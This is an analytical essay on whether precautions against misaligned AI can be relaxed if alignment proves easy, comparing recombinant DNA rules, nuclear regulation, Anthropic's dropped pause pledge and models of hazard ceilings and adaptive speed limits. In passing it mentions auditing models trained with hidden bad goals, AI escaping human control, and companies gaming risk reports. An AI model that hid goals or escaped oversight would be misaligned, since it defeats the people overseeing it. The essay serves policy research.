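As with Y2K, a quiet period is weak evidence of safety if people took precautions against the danger. Suppose experts see a 20% chance that alignment is hard. If it is hard, a serious incident happens in half of all years without precautions and in a tenth of all years with them. If it is easy, no serious incidents happen. The experts will recommend lifting the precautions when their estimate of the chance that alignment is hard falls to 3%, the threshold in the first example of a one-year pause.

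About three quiet years would be enough to convince them without precautions, compared with about 20 if precautions were in place. The gap arises because a quiet year is weaker evidence when precautions work better.

Dropping every precaution for three years would be a dangerous way to learn faster, since if alignment is hard, it would bring an 87.5% chance of at least one serious incident. It also might not work, because if Hubinger is right that good behaviour in systems people can check is weak evidence about systems they can't, years without incidents in weaker models would be weak evidence too, with or without precautions.

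Tests that don't depend on waiting would be more useful. Developers can switch off one precaution at a time inside a sealed environment, where a failure does little harm, and see whether anything goes wrong. They can also train a model to have a hidden bad goal and ask auditors who don't know the goal to find it. If auditors nearly always succeed, their failure to find such goals in ordinary models is evidence that there are none. Optimists would also have a much stronger case if faults became easier to remove with each new, more capable generation of models, and researchers had predicted this in advance. None of these tests could prove anything about a model far more capable than the ones tested.

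Anthropic has already found it hard to establish that a model is safe. In February 2026, it reported that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low (Anthropic, 2026). The tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that developers have more powerful models by the time the results arrive.

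That trial was about misuse, but evidence about alignment would go out of date in the same way, so alignment probably won't become "known to be easy" on a particular date. Experts who start with different estimates will reach the 3% threshold in different years, and an official who fears blame will probably wait until the last of them has reached it.

### How biologists relaxed the recombinant DNA rules

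The Asilomar scientists feared, among other things, that a harmless laboratory bacterium might pick up a gene that let it cause an epidemic. They replaced their moratorium with a scale of containment, which NIH made into guidelines in June 1976. The lowest of the four physical containment levels, P1, was like an ordinary hospital laboratory. At the highest, P4, scientists worked through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets. The guidelines also favoured weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory.

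Fredrickson writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that NIH's rules for recombinant DNA research needed changing within six months. The molecular biologists who wrote them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew how unlikely it was that the biologists' standard bacterium, *E. coli* K-12, could cause an epidemic. Talbot recounts in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not make it dangerous. NIH took another 18 months to change the rules.

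Fredrickson blamed part of the delay on his own agency, which had promised frequent revisions without setting a procedure for them. Opponents could therefore attack the way NIH was changing the rules without having to show that the research was dangerous. Proposals went through two public hearings and a review by the health secretary's staff. For two and a half years, Fredrickson writes, the guidelines were "practically frozen" while the science advanced.

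Opponents also tried to stop the research that would measure the danger. In May 1977, one lawsuit sought to end all recombinant DNA research and another to block a risk study led by Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH. A court refused to block the study in March 1978. The study tested whether DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, could infect animals if a laboratory bacterium carried it. As a baseline, Rowe, Martin and colleagues tested the bare DNA (Israel, Chan et al., 1979, *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*). When injected into mice, it was 10,000 to 100,000 times less infectious than the virus itself. Mice that ate the DNA did not become infected, even at doses at least 1,000 times the amount that typically caused infection when injected.

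The revised guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979. They exempted the least worrying experiments, lowered the containment required for many others, and provided for their own eventual elimination. They also let anyone propose a change. NIH had to publish the proposal at least 30 days before a public meeting of its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. The committee then discussed the proposal and voted, and the NIH director made the decision. Talbot counted a revision about every three months after that.

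*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Judith Johnson, 1982), a briefing for the US Congress, lists the main steps in relaxing them. About 80% of studies used K-12. In January 1980, NIH lowered the containment level for some of the experiments that used it, and many researchers no longer had to send NIH the details of their work. In July 1981, it exempted K-12 research from the guidelines. David Baltimore, one of Asilomar's organisers, had by then proposed making the guidelines voluntary. In February 1982, the advisory committee instead voted 17 to 3 for simpler guidelines that remained mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

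LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the committee for three terms, estimated in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that all this set the research back by two or three years at most. He thought the caution was arguably prudent, given what scientists knew in 1975. His own part in the system may have made him generous, but the strictest rules lasted about two and a half years, which supports his estimate.

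Several things made the rules easier to lift. Scientists burdened by the rules sat on the committee that advised on changing them. Biologists also knew K-12 well, having grown it since the 1920s, and it didn't become more capable while they were testing it. Finally, Congress considered at least 12 bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978 but passed none, so NIH could relax the rules every few months without having to work within a statute.

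The committee long outlasted the fear that led to its creation. By about 1982 it had largely finished its original task, and it then began reviewing human gene therapy experiments. When a later NIH director, Harold Varmus, tried to abolish it in 1996, scientists and others objected. Gene therapy had real dangers, so the committee wasn't useless, but it is an example of an institution finding new work after finishing its first job.

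### Why nuclear power became more expensive

Nuclear power in the United States had the opposite history. Requirements accumulated, and plants became far more expensive. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) studied five decades of American construction in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*. Van Doren reports in *Nuclear Power*, a review of their paper, that costs more than doubled each time the country's nuclear capacity doubled, whereas in most industries costs fall with experience.

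How much of this increase was due to regulation is a matter of dispute. The main positions are as follows:

| Source | Explanation of rising costs |
| --- | --- |
| US Atomic Energy Commission, on 1973 | Regulatory changes and licensing delays, but also late equipment, scarce skilled workers, falling productivity and inflation |
| California Institute of Technology study | After 1970, mainly changes to licensing, including environmental reviews and stricter safety standards |
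| Eash-Gates and colleagues | Many factors, of which safety regulation was one |
| Institute for Progress | Mostly more engineers and managers, whom growing regulation made necessary |

The first entry comes from the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5*. The California study, *Cost escalation in nuclear power*, attributes many of the changes to "intervenors", the outside groups that took part in licensing cases. It also says that electricity companies postponed or cancelled plants because of poor demand or financing.

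According to MIT News, Eash-Gates and colleagues found that later nuclear plants cost more than the first plant built to the same design. New safety rules could explain part of the increase, but Van Doren points to falling productivity in installing materials. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, cites the study's finding that 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1988 came from indirect costs, such as engineering and management, and argues that regulation explains much of this extra labour.

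The accounts can't settle the dispute because these explanations overlap. If a crew stands idle while engineers redraw a pipe, the accounts will show low productivity whether the regulator demanded the change or the engineers had made a mistake. International comparisons help a little. Pielke argues in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that American costs reflected policy choices, since several other countries avoided the increase. Those countries still had safety rules, so the comparison suggests that safety doesn't always make reactors expensive, but it doesn't show how much American safety rules added.

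This history is worrying for AI because requirements can accumulate even when each one is reasonable. A legislature could add a test after one incident, an audit after the next and a licence after a third, and never have a reason to reconsider the total. It could not tell from the reactors' safety record which requirements to drop, because a good record might be due to any of them.

Nuclear power also differs from recombinant DNA in that everyone agrees a reactor can cause a disaster. Regulators could not conclude, as the Falmouth experts did, that the basic danger was absent. AI rules might persist for the same reason. Misuse would remain dangerous even if alignment turned out to be easy, and officials might defend a precaution against misalignment by arguing, sometimes correctly, that it also helps against criminals.

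### AI precautions that gave way early

Experience with AI rules so far suggests that some precautions are loosened before anyone knows whether they are needed. The European Union's AI Act took effect in August 2024, but its duties start in stages. Companies whose AI affects decisions in areas such as hiring, education, credit or law enforcement were due to meet its "high-risk" requirements from 2 August 2026. National Law Review reports that an amendment postponed that date to 2 December 2027. The new date is 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to the law firm Cooley.

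The delay gives officials more time to write the standards and guidelines that companies need in order to comply, according to Pinsent Masons. The EU wasn't responding to evidence that these systems were safe. It also didn't simply loosen its rules, since the same amendment bans additional uses of AI and gives the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The delay is weak evidence about precautions against misaligned AI, because the postponed duties mostly concern things like unfair hiring software and faulty products, not AI that escapes human control.

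Anthropic's pledge to pause is a much more relevant case. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to introducing specified safeguards if its models reached specified levels of capability. If the safeguards weren't ready, the policy implicitly required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer). Anthropic removed that pledge on 24 February 2026.

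Its stated reasons were that the capability levels had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could not provide some of the strongest safeguards alone. Semafor reports that an executive argued it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The pledge had never been as firm as many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that a footnote already allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability without equivalent ones. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused under the old policy. They also say the company had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a halt.

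Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. Williams and Freund thought it better to admit the constraints than to keep a promise Anthropic would not follow, but they worried that others might copy the weaker commitment without the regular risk reports that Anthropic introduced to compensate for it.

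Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had, including the classifiers that block help with biological and chemical weapons, which it had found affordable to run. It had adopted these safeguards when it could no longer rule out the danger, and because its tests can't show that the danger is low, the results won't give it a reason to remove them. The safeguards may therefore last indefinitely, even though an expensive precaution in the same policy eroded.

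If that pattern holds and alignment is easy, competition will limit the waste from precautions that are expensive for the leading developers. A company would drop a promise it had made alone long before that promise cost as much as a permanent law. Precautions are more likely to outlast their purpose if their costs fall on people who don't notice them, or if they protect an established company from competitors. If alignment is hard, the same pattern is alarming, because developers would first drop the precautions that demand the most from them at the most dangerous time.

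Two cases are limited evidence, and later events make them harder to interpret. Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic delayed a training run for at least six weeks, although no policy required it to. A serious accident could also reverse the political mood, and the rules governments adopt afterwards may be harder to remove than anything adopted so far.

### Expiry dates, reviews and delegated powers

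A rule usually stays in force if legislators do nothing, but they can write it to end on a certain date unless they renew it. An expiry date doesn't guarantee that the rule will end, though. The US Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

A rule that expires unless the legislature renews it may lapse while it is still needed. Suppose losing a needed rule does 100 units of harm and keeping an unneeded one does 10. Suppose also that the legislature lets the rule lapse 20% of the time when it is needed and renews it 30% of the time when it isn't. If the rule is instead permanent, suppose the legislature repeals it 5% of the time when it is needed and keeps it 80% of the time when it isn't.

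| Rule | Average loss if alignment is easy | Average loss if alignment is hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expires unless renewed | 3 | 20 |
| Permanent unless repealed | 8 | 5 |

With these invented numbers, an expiry date is better than a permanent rule only if the chance that alignment is hard is below 25%. Renewal votes also give lobbyists regular chances to end a rule. Anyone who thinks AI rules already erode too easily would expect a needed rule to lapse more often than the assumed 20% of the time, which lowers the 25% threshold.

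Scheduled reviews are milder, since nothing changes if the reviewers do nothing. Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, checked eight EU digital laws, including the AI Act, against 14 criteria for adaptability. About three quarters of the laws require somebody to collect data on their effects. But six of the eight use phrases like "where appropriate" that make a review or revision optional, and in all eight only the European Commission can initiate a change. The AI Act schedules reviews of prohibited and high-risk uses every year and of governance every four years. The Commission may propose changes after these reviews but doesn't have to.

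Schrepel also writes that the Commission can add uses to the AI Act's high-risk list but not remove them. That seems to be a mistake, because Article 7(3) lets the Commission remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, provided that the removal doesn't lower the overall level of protection. The second condition may be hard to meet, since removing almost any rule could lower protection a little.

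The power to remove a use is delegated, meaning that legislators let an agency change the details of a rule without passing a new law. The recombinant DNA guidelines were even more flexible, because no law fixed them and any outsider could propose a change. The drawback is that agencies able to relax rules quickly can often tighten them quickly too, as the Commerce Department did with its order on Fable 5.

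*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, recommends combining such tools. It draws on the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener's idea that regulation is itself a technology, with its own benefits and side effects. Because regulators know little about a new technology at first and the technology keeps changing, the paper proposes that they review their rules regularly by default and update them as they learn. It also advises them to expect people to react, for example by evading a rule or turning against it.

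Revising rules through experience works best when mistakes are small enough to correct. The paper treats extreme outcomes separately and suggests that regulators define them and plan for scenarios before any warning signs appear. For misaligned AI, regulators would review the cheaper rules often but require stronger evidence before lifting the few that guard against an irreversible loss of control. Those few rules would therefore be lifted most slowly if alignment is easy.

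Reviewers also need evidence about the risks. NIH published its first full plan for measuring the risks of recombinant DNA in 1979, three years after it issued the guidelines. A law on AI could fund such research from the start, including the sealed tests with one precaution switched off. It could also require the agency in charge to publish, before the first review, which results would lead it to relax the rule. Rules that adjust automatically to the measured danger would leave officials with even less to decide.

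## Which kinds of rule cost least if alignment proves easy?

A *hazard ceiling* can stop restricting developers without anyone having to repeal it. The *hazard* is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. A government sets the highest hazard it will accept, and a developer may go as fast as it likes while the hazard stays below that level. A fixed pause, or a quota on the computing power used for research, sets the timetable directly.

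If alignment is easy, a one-year pause still delays development by a year, while a ceiling may never delay it. A fixed pause has a known end date, but how dangerous development will be by then is unknown. A ceiling limits the danger, but the delay it causes could be anything from zero to decades.

### A model of ceilings and deadlines

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, puts numbers on this contrast. The model follows a leading AI company from the day its AI can do all its software engineering to the day its AI beats top human experts at nearly every mental task. The company divides its computing power between serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. More capable models speed up capability research. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge that protects every later model. The hazard is:

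hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the monthly danger of running the current model, k is the danger of each step to a stronger model, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The hazard halves whenever S grows by 0.69.

The main numbers come from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*. At full speed, the company's journey takes 18 months and, in the group's judgment, has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan notes that a team of forecasters put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10%.

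The AI Futures Project also judged that a strict safety regime would cut the 75% to about 40%. Gan treats that regime as a one-year pause and calculates how productive safety research must be to produce that reduction. With the usual 5% of the company's computing power, a month of research has to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. This *assumed productivity* is the model's weakest number, because nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe.

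The government in the model makes two promises. The hazard will never exceed 0.0492 a month, which is about a 4.8% chance of catastrophe in a month. And no model will arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival would need about a year to catch up. Whether it can keep both promises follows from a short calculation:

1. Without any safety knowledge, merely running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
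2. Cutting the hazard 57-fold takes about 5.8 halvings.
3. If the company puts all its computing power into safety research, it learns only 2.74 times as fast as usual, because of diminishing returns. Each halving then takes 2.9 months.
4. All the halvings together take at least 17.2 months.
5. The company has at most 30 months, the 18 it would need at full speed plus the permitted 12. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no plan can keep both promises.

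The company can't spend all 30 months on safety, since it also has to build the models. Gan's solution is for the company to work only on safety research for up to a year and then follow its original 18-month path. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, so after a year the company has four times as much. Capability research that would have taken half of its computing power now takes an eighth, and the rest can go to safety or customers.

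Gan measures the cost as the share of AI services' value that customers lose. This table gives the results if safety research is as productive as assumed.

| Plan | Lowest productivity at which it keeps both promises (assumed = 1) | Loss over five years | Loss over two years | Risk of catastrophe left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A year of safety research, then all spare computing power on safety | 0.69 | 13% | 100% | 2% |
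| A year of safety research, then the usual 5% on safety | 1.08 | 4.7% | 51% | 9% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% on safety | 1 | 4.1% | 52% | 8% |

The five-year losses look small because services grow so fast in the model that the first two years make up only about a fourteenth of the five-year total. If the journey takes 36 months at full speed, the 13% loss rises to 43% and the 4.1% loss to 6.1%.

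A government that can rule out only productivities below 0.69 has to choose the 13% plan. If productivity is 0.69, the plan leaves a risk of 8%. If productivity is 1, the plan cuts the risk to 2%, but customers lose about three times as much as they needed to lose to bring it down to 8%. In this model, evidence about how well safety research works would therefore be worth up to 9% of five years of services, even if it did nothing to make AI safer.

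### What another month is worth

The model also gives the value of waiting another month, which reduces the total hazard by about m × A − w. Here m is the rate at which a month of safety research lowers later hazard, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of staying with the current AI model for that month. At the start, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 (equivalent to a 75% chance of catastrophe), and w is 0.002. Waiting a month then reduces the total hazard by 0.117, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%.

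This value falls over time and becomes negative after about 16 months, because by then the company is running a dangerous model and little development remains for new knowledge to make safer. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge stops applying to them, the best time to start a one-year pause moves from the beginning to month nine. This resembles Bostrom's argument for pausing late, though Gan finds a late pause better only when both conditions hold.

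The two senses of "easy" affect different parts of the formula. If the danger is low from the start, A is small. For example, if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 5% instead of 75%, and research is as productive as assumed, the first month of waiting cuts the risk to about 4.6%. If research solves the problem quickly, m is large, but the company's ordinary safety work has already removed most of A. If research is three times as productive as assumed, the risk at full speed is about 11%, and a month's wait cuts it to about 9%. In this model, waiting is most valuable when research works but ordinary safety work isn't enough.

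### The same rules in easier worlds

Gan's equations can also be used to calculate what each rule would cost in worlds where alignment is easier, which the paper doesn't do. The next table compares a fixed one-year pause at the start with a ceiling of 0.0492 a month. During the pause, customers keep their usual share of computing power and the research share goes to safety. Under the ceiling, the company complies in about the cheapest way it can. All the figures except the first row's risks and the 4.1% are new calculations.

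| World | Risk at full speed | Risk after the pause | Risk under the ceiling | Five-year loss from the pause | Five-year loss from the ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research as productive as assumed | 75% | 15% | 8% | 3.6% | 4.1% |
| Research twice as productive | 32% | 1% | 11% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Research three times as productive | 11% | 0.4% | 11% | 3.6% | almost none |
| Danger low from the start | 5% | 0.6% | 5% | 3.6% | none |

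The pause costs 3.6% (or about 36% of the first two years' services) whether or not it turns out to be necessary. The ceiling costs nothing in the last row, because the hazard peaks at about 0.044 a month, below the ceiling. If research is three times as productive, the company can comply without delay by raising safety research from 5% to 5.4% of its computing power.

The ceiling sacrifices few services in the easier worlds partly because it allows a lot of danger. It would let a company run a 5% risk of catastrophe at full speed, although a pause would remove most of that risk with a loss of 3.6% of five years of services. Many people would think the pause worthwhile. So the ceiling's advantage is clear only if the danger is very close to zero, or if the government sets the ceiling at the hazard it is willing to accept. A lower ceiling would restrict developers more often, even in the easier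 worlds.

A ceiling saves time in an easy world only if the government fixes it in advance as a level of danger and doesn't tighten it whenever the danger looks smaller. Gan instead sets the ceiling so that compliance uses up the whole permitted year. If the ceiling were calculated the same way for a world with a 5% risk, it would be 0.0018 a month and would delay development just as long.

A company can also obey a ceiling on monthly hazard in a way that gives little protection. In one of Gan's simulations, the company goes at full speed until it hits the ceiling in month 13, and only then slows down and moves its researchers' computing power to safety. The risk of catastrophe is 64.5%, compared with 8% for the cheapest plan that prepares in advance, although both use a year of delay. The hazard stays at the ceiling for many months, and the ceiling doesn't limit the total. Gan mentions a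 budget for total hazard as an alternative.

Ceilings do worst when safety research hardly works. In simulations where the full-speed risk stays at 75% and research is a quarter as productive as assumed, the company must delay 52 months to obey the ceiling. The risk rises by 20 percentage points because the company runs dangerous models during those extra months. A quota that reserves 25% of computing power for safety and leaves 7.7% for capability research keeps the delay at a year and lowers the risk by 15 points. If safety research does nothing, even the quota raises the risk, by about 5 points. Someone who chooses a ceiling because it gives up little if alignment is easy therefore accepts a worse result in some cases where alignment is hard.

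### Keeping options open

Economists have long made the case for delaying a decision until more is known. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), considered whether to develop a natural area. Developing it is permanent, but a government that preserves it can still develop it later. If better information is coming, preserving the area has an extra value, which economists now call *option value*, that an ordinary comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. He showed that someone who replaces an uncertain future with its average will make irreversible decisions too readily.

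Suppose that launching an advanced AI system brings a benefit of 10 units if alignment is easy and a loss of 100 if it is hard, and that there is an 8% chance it is hard. Launching now gains 1.2 units on average. Suppose also that waiting a year would reduce the benefit to 9 units. If the year shows whether alignment is hard, waiting gains 8.3 units on average, because the government can cancel the launch if it is. If the year reveals nothing, waiting and then launching gains only 0.3. Waiting is better than launching now if there is more than about a 12% chance that the year will show whether alignment is hard.

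Arrow and Fisher's result assumes that the cautious choice is reversible, which is only partly true of AI. A government can launch the system a year later, but it can't bring back people who died in the meantime whom the system might have cured. The result also assumes that information will arrive during the wait, and whether it does depends on how people learn about the danger.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

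Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), assume that society learns about a technology's dangers over time, however widely people use it. They also assume that a disaster does more damage the more productive the technology is, and that some industries that adopt it can't stop using it. In their model, adoption should start slowly and speed up as the fear of disaster fades. If the technology is safe, the loss from slow adoption falls mostly in the early years. They also find, counterintuitively, that it may be best to adopt a technology more slowly if it would make the economy grow faster, because there is more to lose if it goes wrong.

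Joshua Gans, in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025), assumes that people discover harms only by using AI. They then learn nothing by delaying, and they discover harms sooner by adopting AI faster. His argument is strongest when people can stop using AI once they discover a harm. It fits a biased hiring program much better than an AI that could escape human control, because nobody could react after the escape.

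Researchers can learn about alignment while they wait by studying the models they already have. But if Hubinger is right that good behaviour in weak systems is little evidence of how strong ones will behave, researchers will be able to learn some things only after somebody trains a stronger model. A complete halt would then keep them from getting the evidence that could justify lifting it, as Kourilsky feared at Asilomar. Training stronger models in small steps, with time to study each one, would let researchers learn in both ways.

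Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, include both in one model. A firm raises the scale of a technology over time and can never lower it. The technology is either beneficial or harmful. The firm knows at least as much about this as the regulator, but it is less cautious, for example because other people would bear part of the harm. The regulator can use taxes, caps or both.

Their best rule is an *adaptive speed limit*. The regulator works out how far it would take the technology itself, given what it knows today, and forbids the firm to go further. The limit changes as the regulator learns, and the firm pays no tax while it stays below the limit. If the firm stops short of the limit, the regulator has no reason to object, because the firm is the less cautious of the two and whatever made it stop would have worried the regulator even more. If the firm wants to go beyond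 the limit, the regulator refuses, because it can't tell whether the firm has good news or is merely reckless.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives society a better result in the worst case, whatever the firm knows or wants. If the technology has a finite number of levels, this is also the only such rule that the regulator would never have reason to replace later. That is encouraging, given that some past rules outlasted their purpose. But the model assumes a regulator who acts in society's interest and doesn't fear blame for loosening a rule too soon.

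The "worst case" in this proof is a firm with bad motives or misleading private information. The limit protects society from such a firm, but it depends on the regulator's own estimate of how dangerous AI is. If alignment is easy and the regulator starts out pessimistic, the limit will stay low until the regulator sees evidence that the danger is lower. An adaptive speed limit therefore causes little needless delay only if that evidence arrives soon and the regulator believes it.

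Koh and Sanguanmoo describe another version in which slowing down also gives people time to make a harmful technology safe, which gets harder the further the technology has advanced. This matches the second sense of "easy", in which the danger is real but research removes it.

A regulator should not loosen the limit merely because nothing has gone wrong. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo looked for the way of learning that would do society the most harm when rules are weak. They found that it resembles real life, in that as long as no disaster happens, the firm becomes just confident enough to keep going.

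Suppose a regulator would stop if the chance that a technology is dangerous were above 3%, and a firm would stop only if it were above 10%. If the estimate starts at 9% and falls to 8% after a year without a disaster, the firm would continue throughout, though the regulator would have stopped at the start. Koh and Sanguanmoo are concerned here with rare, extreme disasters, including an AI catastrophe. They cite Sam Altman's claim that gradual release is the best way to make AI safe as an example of the reasoning that worries them.

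### Promises that depend on a warning sign

A *conditional commitment* is a promise to take a specified measure if a specified warning sign appears. If alignment is easy, it costs much less than a fixed pause, because developers pay for the tests but stop work only after a false alarm. The risk is that the sign won't appear when it should.

The earlier example compared a one-year pause with going ahead. Suppose a developer instead promises to pause only if a test finds signs of misalignment. The test raises a false alarm 10% of the time if alignment is easy and detects the danger 60% of the time if it is hard. Suppose also that a pause after a warning works as well as an immediate one.

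| Choice | Average loss if alignment is easy | Average loss if alignment is hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause for a year | 2 | 30 |
| Pause only after a warning | 0.2 | 58 |
| Go ahead | 0 | 100 |

With these numbers, the conditional promise is the best choice if the chance that alignment is hard is between about 0.5% and 6%, and the immediate pause is better above that. If the test detected the danger 90% of the time, the promise would be best up to about 20%. Better tests therefore reduce the cost of caution if alignment proves easy, because a cautious government can rely on the promise in cases where it would otherwise need an immediate pause.

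Gan's model is a reason to doubt that a late pause works as well as an early one. In the model, three quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the last three months of the journey, and a pause becomes counterproductive just as the danger becomes obvious. A sign that appears only in very capable models may therefore come too late to be useful.

Some conditional promises also cost nothing if alignment proves hard, because nobody ever has to keep them. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic's first pledge to slow down, earlier in 2026, applied only if every competitor did the same, and calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept". A promise can avoid this problem if it depends on a sign that the developer can't easily influence or argue about. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That commitment has no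 stated sign, so nobody outside the company could tell when it applied.

### Amodei's speed limits

Amodei's essay also proposes federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and limits on the pace of the most capable models. If alignment proves easy, the cost of each element depends on whether its requirements change with the evidence of danger.

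The limit on self-improvement is mainly a fixed rule. According to UA.News, a company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to develop its successors. Safety work would be exempt, within narrow limits. Anthropic has started with a voluntary 14-day wait. Amodei compares the rule to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction.

Gan models a similar rule, under which capability research always uses the model from some months earlier. By Gan's equations, a three-month lag would lengthen the 18-month journey to about 21.5 months. The delay would be the same whether alignment was easy or hard, but it would be much shorter than a year's pause, and customers could use the new models in the meantime.

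The responsible agency could extend the wait considerably. If it could also shorten the wait when the evidence was good, the rule would be closer to an adaptive speed limit. The power only to extend the wait would not help if alignment proved easy.

Amodei describes two ways the law could restrict the most capable models. It could limit the computing power used to make models more capable, or it could forbid companies to train and deploy models above a certain level of capability without adequate safeguards. He prefers the second and would let an agency set the levels. A limit on computing power is a quota that costs the same whether or not the danger is real. A capability threshold is more flexible because a company with the safeguards can continue.

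A capability threshold is based on what a model could do if it turned against people, whereas a hazard ceiling would also account for whether it would do so. If alignment proves easy, models would remain perfectly obedient as they passed each threshold, but the company would still have to install more safeguards each time. That may be right for preventing misuse, but as protection against misalignment it would be wasteful unless the agency also accepted good evidence of alignment as a reason to relax the requirement.

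Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a response that proposes something more like an adaptive speed limit. UA.News reports that they want a cap on how far AI may surpass humans, which would rise in steps as safety methods improve. To reach the next step, a company would have to prove that it had protected itself against the risks of that step, starting with whether people can see and understand what the model is doing. If alignment is easy and companies can prove it, the cap would rise quickly. The proposal doesn't explain what governments would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

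### Can anyone measure the danger?

An adaptive rule requires someone to judge how dangerous a model is, and nobody can do that reliably. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a 2023 study of experts and forecasters in which the 75th-percentile estimate of extreme risk from AI was about 100 times the 25th-percentile estimate.

In Gan's scenario, errors of that size would greatly change when the ceiling takes effect. If the assessor estimates the hazard correctly, the ceiling first restricts a company at full speed in month 13. A tenfold overestimate moves that to within the first two weeks, while a tenfold underestimate delays it until the last three weeks, when most of the danger has already passed. Gan assumes that the assessor's estimate is correct and that the company obeys the ceiling.

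Companies may also cheat. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports requiring risk reports but can't see how a law could specify one that would be hard for a determined company to game. He says Anthropic has already written one safety document to satisfy California's law and another that it actually uses. He also thinks tests and audits may lack enforcement, and that the companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised. OpenAI wants to track capability partly by how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that companies calculate this differently, so the figures are hard to compare.

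If alignment is easy, a company that games a ceiling escapes a restriction that nobody needed. Gaming therefore hardly weakens the claim that adaptive rules cost little in that case, though it is a reason to doubt that they protect people if alignment is hard. The error that matters if alignment is easy is an assessor seeing danger that isn't there, and assessors who fear blame are likely to make it.

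Fixed rules also need measurement, but of simpler things. An inspector can detect large amounts of computing power and can distinguish training a model from serving customers. Distinguishing safety research from capability research is much harder, which weakens both quotas reserved for safety and Amodei's waiting period, which exempts safety work. Tech Trenches points out that under Anthropic's own 14-day rule, the company decides which work counts as safety. A complete halt to training is the easiest rule to check but the least adaptable.

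A regulator could combine the two by making a short fixed wait the default and shortening it for companies that provide good evidence. The fixed wait would work even if the evidence was poor, and if alignment proved easy, an honest company could avoid most of the delay. The burden of proof would fall on the company, which knows most about its models. A company could still shorten its wait with a misleading report, so the regulator would need some evidence that the company didn't produce.

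Gan's model also suggests that, to reduce the cost of caution, a regulator needs good grounds for ruling out the lowest estimates of how well safety research works, but not an exact figure for the hazard. Part of that question can be tested now, by checking whether a method developed on one model still works on a much stronger one. If half of the knowledge is lost in the transfer, then at the assumed productivity even the plan that costs 13% fails to keep to the ceiling. Anthropic's automated researchers have tested such transfer only on somewhat larger models, and only for faults that people could already score.

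## Which early decisions would be regretted most, and which least?

A government can impose a fixed pause, adopt an adaptive rule, do nothing, or spend a little on preparation and decide later. An example with invented numbers compares these choices.

Suppose misaligned AI would cause a loss of 1,000 units if alignment is hard and nobody takes precautions, and no loss if alignment is easy. A government can:

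- do nothing;
- prepare, for example by hiring people who can test models, which costs 1 unit and cuts the loss by a tenth;
- adopt an adaptive rule, which restricts developers only as far as the evidence of danger requires, costs 3 units if alignment is easy and 40 if it is hard, and cuts the loss by half;
- impose a fixed pause, which costs 40 units either way and cuts the loss by 60%.

The regret columns show how much worse each choice is than the best choice for the same world.

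| Choice | Loss if easy | Loss if hard | Regret if easy | Regret if hard | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 560 | 560 |
| Prepare | 1 | 901 | 1 | 461 | 461 |
| Adaptive rule | 3 | 540 | 3 | 100 | 100 |
| Fixed pause | 40 | 440 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

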